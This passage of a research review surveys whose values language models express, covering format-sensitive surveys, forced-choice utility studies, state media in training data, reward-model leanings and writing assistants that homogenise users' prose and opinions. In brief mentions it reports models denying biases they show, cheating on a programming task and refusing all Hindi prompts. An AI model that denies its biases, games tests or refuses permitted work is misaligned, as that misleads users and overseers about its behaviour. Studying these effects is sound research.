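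Alignment scores can't detect this kind of inconsistency because they treat each question separately. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, also measured which opinions go together, such as whether people who value family highly tend to respect authority as well. They compared two ways of making a small model answer like ten groups, including liberals, Germans and women. Training it on posts from online forums for each group brought it closer to people's answers on individual questions. Telling it which group to imitate reproduced the links between answers slightly better, but neither method reproduced them well. A model could therefore match the share of people who support each policy while combining those views in ways few people do.

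### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that many of these results may depend more on the questionnaire than on the model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that pollsters had asked in 15 countries. They varied the format without changing what the questions meant, in some versions by reversing the order of the options and in others by asking for an option's number instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the changes in format often moved the models' answers by more than that. A researcher who finds that a model's answers are closer to Germany's than to Nigeria's might therefore have found the reverse with the options in the opposite order.

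The same researchers tested preferences that models don't state directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs that differed in tone, for example individualist or collectivist, and asked the five models which letter they preferred. Some preferences changed considerably when the models had to give reasons first, or when the prompt told them to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. This is weaker evidence than the result from reversing the options, because giving reasons can change a person's mind too, and a coach and a manager may reasonably disagree about a modest letter.

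Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the human answers for different countries were from one another, or 1.94 times with a specially optimised prompt. Part of the first ratio may be an effect of averaging. National figures average thousands of individual views, so they lie close together, while a model has to pick a single option each time. A randomly chosen Nigerian's answers would probably also be further from the national figures than those figures are from one another.

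The objection about format doesn't apply to some of the findings above. Zhang and colleagues let the models write freely, so there were no options to reorder, although their results depend on GPT-4o's judgment and on their choice of requests. Bruinsma and colleagues averaged over 77 tasks and three framings. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and tried other prompts, and their results held.

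Wightman and colleagues' results could depend more on how the questions were asked, because they used one wording, one order and one language. They tested the effect of randomness in the models' answers by repeatedly redrawing from the 20 answers to each question. DeepSeek V4's most common answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 items, but the gaps between groups remained stable. However, if all ten models tend to favour, say, the first option in a list, they would all share the resulting error, and redrawing their answers wouldn't reveal it. The safest result is that the models' answers match those of educated and wealthy people more closely, since Santurkar and colleagues also found this in the United States with shuffled options. The exact ranking of the countries is less certain.

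Newer models may also be more consistent across languages, but not all of them are. In Barmettler's test, GPT-5.4 voted consistently across German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of the referendums, while Mistral did so on only 50 per cent. Any comparison between a model like Mistral and a political party therefore needs to specify the language.

### Forced choices between groups

The effect of format is largest in studies that ask which people a model would favour. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another number elsewhere. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. They then fitted a curve for each kind of outcome X:

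U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

N is the number of lives, a_X determines how much additional lives matter, and b_X is the utility of a single life. The exchange rate between countries X and Y is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both, this ratio is exp((b_Y − b_X)/a).

In an invented example where a is 0.5 and one life in country Y has a utility 1 higher than one life in country X, the exchange rate is about 7.4 lives in X for one in Y. If a is 0.25, so that the number of lives affects the model's choices less, the same utility difference gives about 55 to one. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference in a model that isn't very sensitive to how many people it saves.

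By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues call such biases "deeply ingrained" and note that the model may deny them when asked directly.

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 11 countries. When GPT-4o had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", the model chose it in every comparison. This isn't an exact replication, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, but the contrast between their own two scales is clear.

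The neutral answers make it hard to argue that GPT-4o values an American life less in any ordinary sense. A shopper who has to pick one of two identical tins may always take the one on the left without believing it is better. But a company would also train a model to answer "no preference", and a model could give that answer and still favour one group when making decisions. The forced choices measure how a model breaks a tie, which would matter if someone gave it a decision in which it had to choose.

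Other forced-choice studies compare groups within a society. In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) had three small models choose between 15 groups defined by race, gender or both, across eight policy areas. All three ranked marginalised groups highest and dominant groups lowest. The base models already had this ranking, and tuning made it several times stronger. Adding the separate gaps for race and gender overestimated the largest combined gap by 26 to 40 per cent, so testing each characteristic separately would exaggerate how differently a model treats people at the two extremes.

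That study gave the models the groups' names. The experiments on African American English showed that a model can still disadvantage a group's members when dialect is the only clue to who they are.

The tilt is much smaller when gender is a detail in a larger dilemma. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max, sided with the woman in 51.8 to 54.6 per cent of decisions about family, work, education and citizenship. The tilt is statistically significant in every model, but it would change few individual decisions.

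*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to test whether such preferences survive a change of context. GPT-5.2 chose between groups of one to ten people in emergency triage and visa processing, with each pair presented in both orders. The prompts also included influences towards one group or the other, to measure how much each changed the implied exchange rate. Triage is a fairer setting for a forced choice than an abstract question about the worth of lives, because a hospital with one free bed has to choose whom to admit.

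## How training puts values into a model

To find out which step of training made a model's survey answers closer to Swedes' than to Bulgarians', researchers need to change one step and hold the others fixed. Outsiders can do this only with open models. With commercial models, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as the phrases a model can complete from memory or the differences between its answers in two languages.

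### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese state media text from its source to chatbots' answers. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of training text derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. This was 12 times the number that matched a similar quantity of text from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so excluding those sites would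 leave most of the scripted wording in the training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether five of their models had memorised any of this material. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. This means the companies very probably trained on such text, though a model can memorise a slogan without favouring its message in other answers.

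The researchers could directly test whether the text changes a model's answers only on an open model. They took Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on very little Chinese, and continued its training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary web pages, then fine-tuned them all on the same English instructions. They used GPT-4o to compare these versions' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a version trained without the extra Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model replied that it is, while the version trained on 64,000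 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. Part of the shift therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripted articles add to it. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because the model learned from these articles last, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. A company would instead mix the articles with all the other text it had collected.

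The evidence that state media influence commercial models is weaker. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers to hide which language each had come from. Nine research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of pairs. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. Because the researchers chose the language, the result shows that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer, but not that state media are the reason. Chinese internet users who sincerely approve of their government would have a similar effect on the training text, and so would censors who delete criticism, although censorship is also a form of state control.

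The gap also appeared with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It was wider in larger models. 88 per cent of Claude Opus's answers were more favourable in Chinese, compared with 69 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to answer favourably in its own language compared with English. Questions about the United States and China in the same languages didn't show this pattern, so the models weren't just more complimentary in Turkmen or Vietnamese. This is only a correlation, because countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth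 and in how much text their citizens put online, and 37 countries are too few to separate all these influences.

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. For a companion site, Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase test and both language comparisons on newer models. All of them still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was associated with more favourable answers in the national language (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed many more of the state-media phrases, so two years of development had not reduced the problem.

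Governments can also influence a model by regulating the company that makes it, which may have a larger effect. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered 99 per cent of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in English as well as Chinese.

### Different values in different languages

Attitudes to social issues can also vary with the language of the prompt. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* describes a small test in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models scored topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raised those for religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. The models may have picked up the attitudes of people who write in Arabic, but culture doesn't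 explain every difference between languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer in Hindi all 20 times, which probably has more to do with its safety training than with Hindi speakers' beliefs.

Other studies disagree about how consistent these differences are. According to MIT Sloan, Lu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE emphasised relationships and context when prompted in Chinese, and independence and analysis when prompted in English. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes that finding. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also compared English with Chinese and found significant differences on only a few cultural dimensions. GPT's answers, for example, differed in how much they favoured avoiding uncertainty and planning for the long term.

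*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English with the same prompts in the user's own language, keeping the user's stated country the same. Switching to the user's language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but didn't significantly change GPT-5.4's. AI companies collect much of their training text from the same web, so the opposite shifts are hard to explain by the text alone. Differences in later training are a likelier cause.

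A model that changes its answer with the language hasn't necessarily moved closer to the views of the people who speak it. Some shifts look more like malfunctions than values. In Barmettler's test on Swiss referendums, Llama voted yes 94 per cent of the time in Italian and 54 per cent in French, on identical proposals. Mistral voted yes 17 per cent of the time in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, although it also refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions on moral dilemmas with the moral values of native speakers of the same language, and found only sparse and inconsistent links.

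Comparisons between models may be safer than statements about one model. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested eleven models on the same scenarios in English and Russian. Each scenario had two defensible courses of action, and the tests also varied the topic, the model's assigned role and the randomness of its answers. Such changes could move scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models mostly stayed in the same order. A model that is more secular than the others in English is therefore likely to be more secular in Russian too, even if its score differs.

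### What the base model passes on

Collected text can also influence a model's values indirectly, through the language model that the reward model is built on. Christian and colleagues' examples of "Love" from a Gemma-based reward model and "Freedom" from a Llama-based one came from a single question. To test whether the contrast was general, they gave ten leading reward models 54 wordings of a request for the greatest or the worst thing ever. They then ranked 263 words by the scores the models gave them. Experts had sorted these words into agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("friends", "family").

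Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect approval. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results). If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time, so the difference is consistent but moderate. Llama-based models favoured agency words only relative to Gemma-based ones, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring tokens in both families, by 5 to 0 on average for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

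The same contrast was already present in the Llama and Gemma language models themselves. The researchers showed this partly by rearranging the formula for tuning, so that it gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

r(x,y) = (1/β) · ln(p_tuned(y|x) / p_base(y|x)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The formula can compare any two models, even if neither was made from the other. If Gemma is the starting model and Llama the result, the formula shows which answers a reward would have to favour to produce Llama's habits. Very rare tokens can dominate the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so the researchers gave more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to use. "Freedom" then ranked first of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead only of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in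 all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The estimate that a substantial reduction takes around 100,000 comparisons comes from runs on another dataset, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. Even 100,000 may not be enough for other models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's did, and after 100,000 comparisons they still hadn't converged with either family. A striking gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although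 that team's method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

These training runs are good causal evidence that the choice of starting model affects the reward model's values. They don't show which documents are responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training text. Their makers had also already fine-tuned the versions used in the experiment. This may have contributed to the contrast, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the untuned versions showed the same contrast.

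### What example answers and comparisons teach

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked a model's opinions during fine-tuning. Its 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", covered 11 topics and came from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92 per cent.

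One study compared two popular sets of example answers by training four base models on them, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains synthetic examples from GPT-3.5. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and instead made supportive answers 15 points more likely.

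The models picked up the stances of the examples they were trained on. Among examples related to the test questions, 72 per cent of WildChat's were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets were meant to make models better at following instructions, and neither team set out to teach opinions on immigration. The same base model shifted toward different stances when trained on different data, which is strong evidence that the examples caused the change.

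Preference learning had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues continued training on two widely used sets of comparisons between answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three methods. PPO trains a separate reward model and penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting point. DPO learns directly from the comparisons but still measures each answer against the starting model, while SimPO learns from them without using the starting model. The table shows how much the average probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback.

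| Topic | PPO (percentage points) | DPO (percentage points) | SimPO (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for most of the table but not for climate change, where SimPO produced a 27-point change, larger than the shift towards support that Alpaca produced on immigration. It is safer to conclude that training on ordinary comparisons usually changes a model's stances less than training on example answers does.

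This happens because of how the paired answers differ. When the researchers classified the answers in both datasets, they found that the preferred and rejected ones mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration and the rater picks the clearer one, the choice trains the reward model to favor clarity. A stance that earns no extra reward does not become more common through tuning, however large β is. A set of comparisons can therefore make a word like "delve" far more common while barely changing the stance of answers about abortion.

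To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. When they marked the supportive answers on immigration as better, DPO made the smaller Llama model 53 points more likely to express support, and SimPO made it 15 points more likely. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because opposition had been rare in its answers. PPO changed almost nothing in either case. The researchers attribute this to PPO's penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. Preference learning can therefore change a model's values, but the result depends on the answer pairs, the method and the opinions the model already expresses.

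Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from commercial models. It compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions made by giving their base models only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The released and SFT-only versions were remarkably similar in how often they refused harmless requests, cheated on a programming task or chose wrongly in a dilemma. These tests measure safety rather than opinions, and the paper doesn't extend the result to other companies' models. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model, because the released and SFT-only versions share a base model and both had supervised fine-tuning.

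Developers can use example answers to give a model chosen traits. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, staff trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that describe Gemini as having certain traits, and then on invented chats in which it displays them. Training on the chats worked well even in situations unlike the training examples. Removing a trait is harder, and Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting training examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

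Example answers can quickly replace a base model's stances on the subjects they cover while leaving its other stances largely intact. All versions of Llama 2 in the experiment with the Chinese articles went through the same English fine-tuning afterwards, and the slant towards the Chinese government remained, presumably because few of the instructions concerned Chinese politics. Bhatia and colleagues measured only the changes after pretraining and left the base model's own contribution for later work, so their results don't show that the base model matters little.

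### Whose opinions reward models match

Where the answers in a pair do differ in values, it matters which of them the reward model scores higher. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion polls. A reward model doesn't answer questions, so Elle had it score every option as a reply and turned the scores into shares:

share of option c = exp(r(q,c)) / sum of exp(r(q,k)) over all options k

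When there are only two options, this is the formula that predicts which answer a rater will choose. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups, using the same kind of alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues.

Overall agreement with people depended mostly on which reward model was used. In a second dataset, covering people from many countries, scores for all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The result for education is less secure than the one for income, because the models' orderings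 of education groups correlated at only 0.42, compared with 0.91 for income groups.

This is nearly the reverse of the usual finding about finished assistants, whose survey answers tend to match those of educated and wealthy people. The method may explain the difference. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the formula produces nearly equal shares, which fit a divided group better than a nearly unanimous one. The ranking would then reflect how divided each group is as well as what its members think. Or reward models may in fact lean this way but have little influence on an assistant's stances, as Bhatia and colleagues' results would suggest. Nobody has put the same survey questions to both a reward model and the assistant trained with it, so both explanations remain open.

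The result also doesn't reliably describe the raters, because Elle didn't survey them, part of a reward model's leaning comes from its base model, and the preference data may have come from other models instead of people.

Elle also tested for stereotypes, for example by describing a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asking who had probably planted the bomb. Some reward models tended to favour the stereotyped answer, while others tended to favour the reply that there was no way to know. Adding instructions to the prompt to favour a particular group's views didn't overcome the reward models' biases.

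### Predicting values from training data

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 research post, seems to contradict *Value Drifts*. It describes testing Olmo 3 7B after each training stage with 43,960 requests, each of which involves an implicit choice between two of 265 values. The model's ranking of the values changed considerably during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference learning. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose in the first stage and fell in the second, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom fell and then rose. The final stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could check, changed the ranking little.

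The two results probably describe different things. *Value Drifts* measures whether a model supports or opposes a position, while many of the changes in Olmo 3 concern how readily it refuses a request. Two answers can take the same view of immigration but differ in whether they comply with a doubtful instruction, so training on such pairs could change a model's refusals without changing its positions. The data also differed. Half of Olmo 3's model-made comparisons paired a large model's answer with a tiny model's, and these models may differ in caution as well as in skill. Running both tests on the same model would settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

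The researchers then tried to predict these changes from the training data before any training. They estimated the direction in which each example would push the model, most successfully by using the model's internal activations (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text). They estimated a direction for each of the 265 values in the same way, using answers that strongly expressed it. They then used the average overlap between the examples' directions and a value's direction to predict how much that value would rise or fall compared with the others.

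The forecasts were usually better than chance, and were nearly the same when made from only 1 per cent of a dataset. The activations gave a moderately accurate forecast for a dataset of faulty computer code, which weakened some safety-related values although its prompts had nothing to do with them. A method based only on the meaning of the text did not predict this weakening. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall together with refusals, so a forecast that the model will refuse less often can get much of the ranking right without identifying how the data affect any particular value.

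The method failed most clearly on the part of HH-RLHF meant to make models harmless. The preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training on this data would make Olmo 3 safer, but Olmo 3 became less safe. Even the preferred answers were much less safe than what Olmo 3 would have written without this training.

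## What writing assistance does to its users' language and opinions

People who write with a language model may adopt some of its defaults, first in their wording and sometimes in their opinions. Some researchers have studied this with ordinary models, which shows how a model's own defaults change a text. Others told the model to argue for one side. Those experiments show how much suggestions can influence a writer, but they probably exaggerate the effect of everyday tools.

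### From a suggestion to a sentence

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written a short piece on whether social media is good for society. While they wrote, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested a continuation at the cursor whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed the assistant to praise social media for some writers and criticise it for others. During the interview, each writer watched a replay of their writing session and described what they had been thinking.

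One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media. The assistant suggested sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment, and the writer accepted some of them because they "weren't wrong".

The other interviews suggest that this sequence is common. A suggestion appeared before the writers had finished thinking, and they stopped to read it. They asked themselves whether they agreed, which took less effort than working out what to say, and some accepted sentences that merely didn't contradict their views. They then made the text their own by adding an example from their lives or changing "however" to "but", but often kept the underlying idea. They felt in control because they could reject or change anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Even an unwelcome suggestion could set the subject. One writer who disliked the assistant's praise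 of social media began writing counterarguments to it.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an experiment that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had run for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, which used the same kind of one-sided assistant. Writers who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they had typed themselves. Some of this link may exist because writers raised a topic first and the assistant continued it. Assistants were assigned at random, so comparing the groups avoids that problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to harms such as addiction and bullying than people writing alone did.

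On average, writers took 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, probably because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

### Converging styles

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in their country all their lives. Each person wrote four short pieces in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose some of the writers in each country to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an ordinary model that they hadn't told to favour any culture.

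With suggestions, the average time per piece fell from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35 per cent) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30 per cent). The two savings did not differ significantly. The researchers based their claim that Americans benefited more on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions, and about 53 per cent of their finished text came from the model, compared with 42 per cent for Americans. Dividing by accepted suggestions tends to lower the score of anyone who accepts many, so this is weak evidence that the tool served Indians worse, though they did use more of the model's wording for a similar time saving.

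Suggestions also made the two groups' writing more alike. Agarwal and colleagues used an embedding model to score the similarity of Indian and American pieces on the same topic, and the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To find the direction of the change, they looked at cases where only one group had suggestions. Indians with suggestions moved towards the Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans with suggestions moved towards the Indians' by 0.12. When both groups had suggestions, similarity rose by 0.44 standard deviations. The writing therefore converged more towards American than Indian writing, but much of the convergence probably came from both groups moving towards the model's phrasing.

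The assistance changed more than the subjects people chose. A program trained to tell Indian and American writers apart was right 90.6 per cent of the time for unassisted writing and 83.5 per cent for assisted writing. For the emails to a boss, which seldom mention anything distinctively Indian or American, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Better grammar can't fully explain this, because grammatical errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

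The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Few writers gave up their own favourites. Five of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with three of the 24 without. But writers with suggestions described their choices differently. In the researchers' examples, an Indian writing alone about Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows, while one writing with suggestions describes family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which is also accurate but would fit many other festivals.

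Many people use a model to polish a finished draft instead. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, examined what this does in a project covering more than 880,000 texts. For one experiment they had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers, all written before ChatGPT. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and compared the variance of the scores, or how widely they are spread. They report that the variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 main comparisons, by 21 to 50 per cent, while the meaning of the texts stayed nearly the same. This is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what people write. In one of the other two comparisons the fall could have been due to chance, and in the other, where Llama corrected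 the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose.

Sourati and colleagues also looked for the same change in published writing from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of complexity fell among 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts, although it had already been falling among the abstracts. On Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news, the share of text that a detector classed as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variance. This evidence is weaker than that from the rewriting experiment because other things also changed in those years, and because the Reddit result relies on AI use up to 20 months earlier, while the data cover only about 24 months after ChatGPT's release.

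To see whose style the rewritten texts resembled, the researchers trained programs on unassisted writing to guess an author's characteristics, then ran them on the rewritten versions. The guesses became less accurate, and the errors consistently leaned towards older people, men and Democrats, and towards people with stronger moral concerns but less empathy. The shift towards Democrats was especially large. A program may favour one answer simply because rewritten text is unlike the text it was trained on, so these results don't establish that the language models write like people in these groups.

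The researchers argue that rewriting erases many of the links between people's words and their characteristics, but some of the links they count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, for instance, fell from 0.075 to 0.060, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant. Other links weakened considerably. Men used fewer negative emotion words than women in the original texts, and after rewriting the difference was about a third as large.

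### How readers see the writer

Human readers are a better test of the impression a text makes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Each person rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An ordinary model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, all current in mid-2025) then wrote a paragraph based on the person's rating, reasons or full paragraph. Participants had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and their own.

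Users edited the model's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63 per cent of cases, they preferred the model's paragraph to their own. Convenience is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph. In about half of these cases, they said that the model's version reflected their opinion better.

The researchers then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people, who didn't know that a model had written any of them. These readers judged the text and its writer on 29 points. The table compares assisted paragraphs, including any edits, with those the same writers wrote on their own. It leaves out the 16 per cent of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, since they would be unlikely to send the assisted one.

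| What readers judged | Change with assistance |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 points out of 100 |
| How optimistic the writer was | +9.6 points |
| How clear the paragraph was | +9.5 points |
| How confident the writer was | +7.8 points |
| How extreme the writer's political opinion was | +4.5 points |
| How angry the writer was | −3.7 points |
| Higher level of education | odds multiplied by 5.3 |
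| Higher income | odds multiplied by 4.4 |
| Native speaker of English | odds multiplied by 4.1 |
| White | odds multiplied by 1.1 |

If readers would take half of a group of writers for native speakers when they write unassisted, they would take about 80 per cent for native speakers when they write with assistance. That multiplies the odds of the judgment by about 4.1, but doesn't make it 4.1 times as common. Many of those judgments would be right in Britain, where most people are native speakers. But Röttger and colleagues found that assistance made readers' impressions less accurate overall, judged against the writers' descriptions of themselves.

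The three models had very similar effects, and what the writer gave the model mattered more than which model it was. Across the 20 judgments on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the person's rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. People who write a draft first therefore keep more of the impression they would have made alone.

The writers were happy for a model to make them seem clearer, but most did not want it to make them seem more extreme. They still approved paragraphs that had this effect, perhaps because they didn't know about it. To test this explanation, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the model's paragraph or preferred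 it to their own.

The researchers next tried to change the model's output, with another 769 writers. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. A more elaborate method, reranking, worked better. The model wrote ten versions, and two reward models trained on the earlier readers' ratings helped to choose between them. One predicted the position that readers would see in each version, s, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict the position that readers would see in the writer's own paragraph, t. The difference in extremity is

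δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|.

A positive δ means the version seems more extreme than the writer's own text would. The system chose the version with the smallest penalty, which was 0.688 × |δ| if δ was positive and 0.448 × |δ| otherwise. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to seeming more extreme and to seeming more moderate. Suppose, for example, t is 70 and two versions score 80 and 58. The first has a δ of 10 and a penalty of 6.9. The second has a δ of −12 and a penalty of 5.4, so the system would pick the second version even though it is slightly further from the writer's own position.

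Reranking the model's paragraphs to choose less extreme versions cut the increase in apparent extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the model's paragraph from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. Readers tend to see confident and clear writers as more extreme, so reranking also removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. A company that fixed the problem this way would be offering a product that fewer people prefer.

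The changes can also affect readers' behaviour and opinions. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 people 20 pence for each paragraph they read and let them pass any part of it to the writer, telling them that the money would triple and that the writer could return some of it. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the last experiment, with 7,996 readers, assisted paragraphs shifted opinions towards the writer's position by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones.

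Both effects were larger for the pairs of paragraphs that readers saw as most different, and the least different pairs showed no significant gain in persuasion. The researchers conclude that the distortion itself caused the effects. But the models changed readers' impressions most when a person's own writing was weak, so the most different pairs probably included many weak originals, and readers may simply have trusted the better paragraph.

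### Help for people whom readers mark down

Someone who has lost jobs because of how they write English may see these effects as a benefit. Readers judge people by their writing, and some models rate people differently based on their dialect. An assistant gives second-language speakers the polished prose that others learned to write at school or pay an editor to produce.

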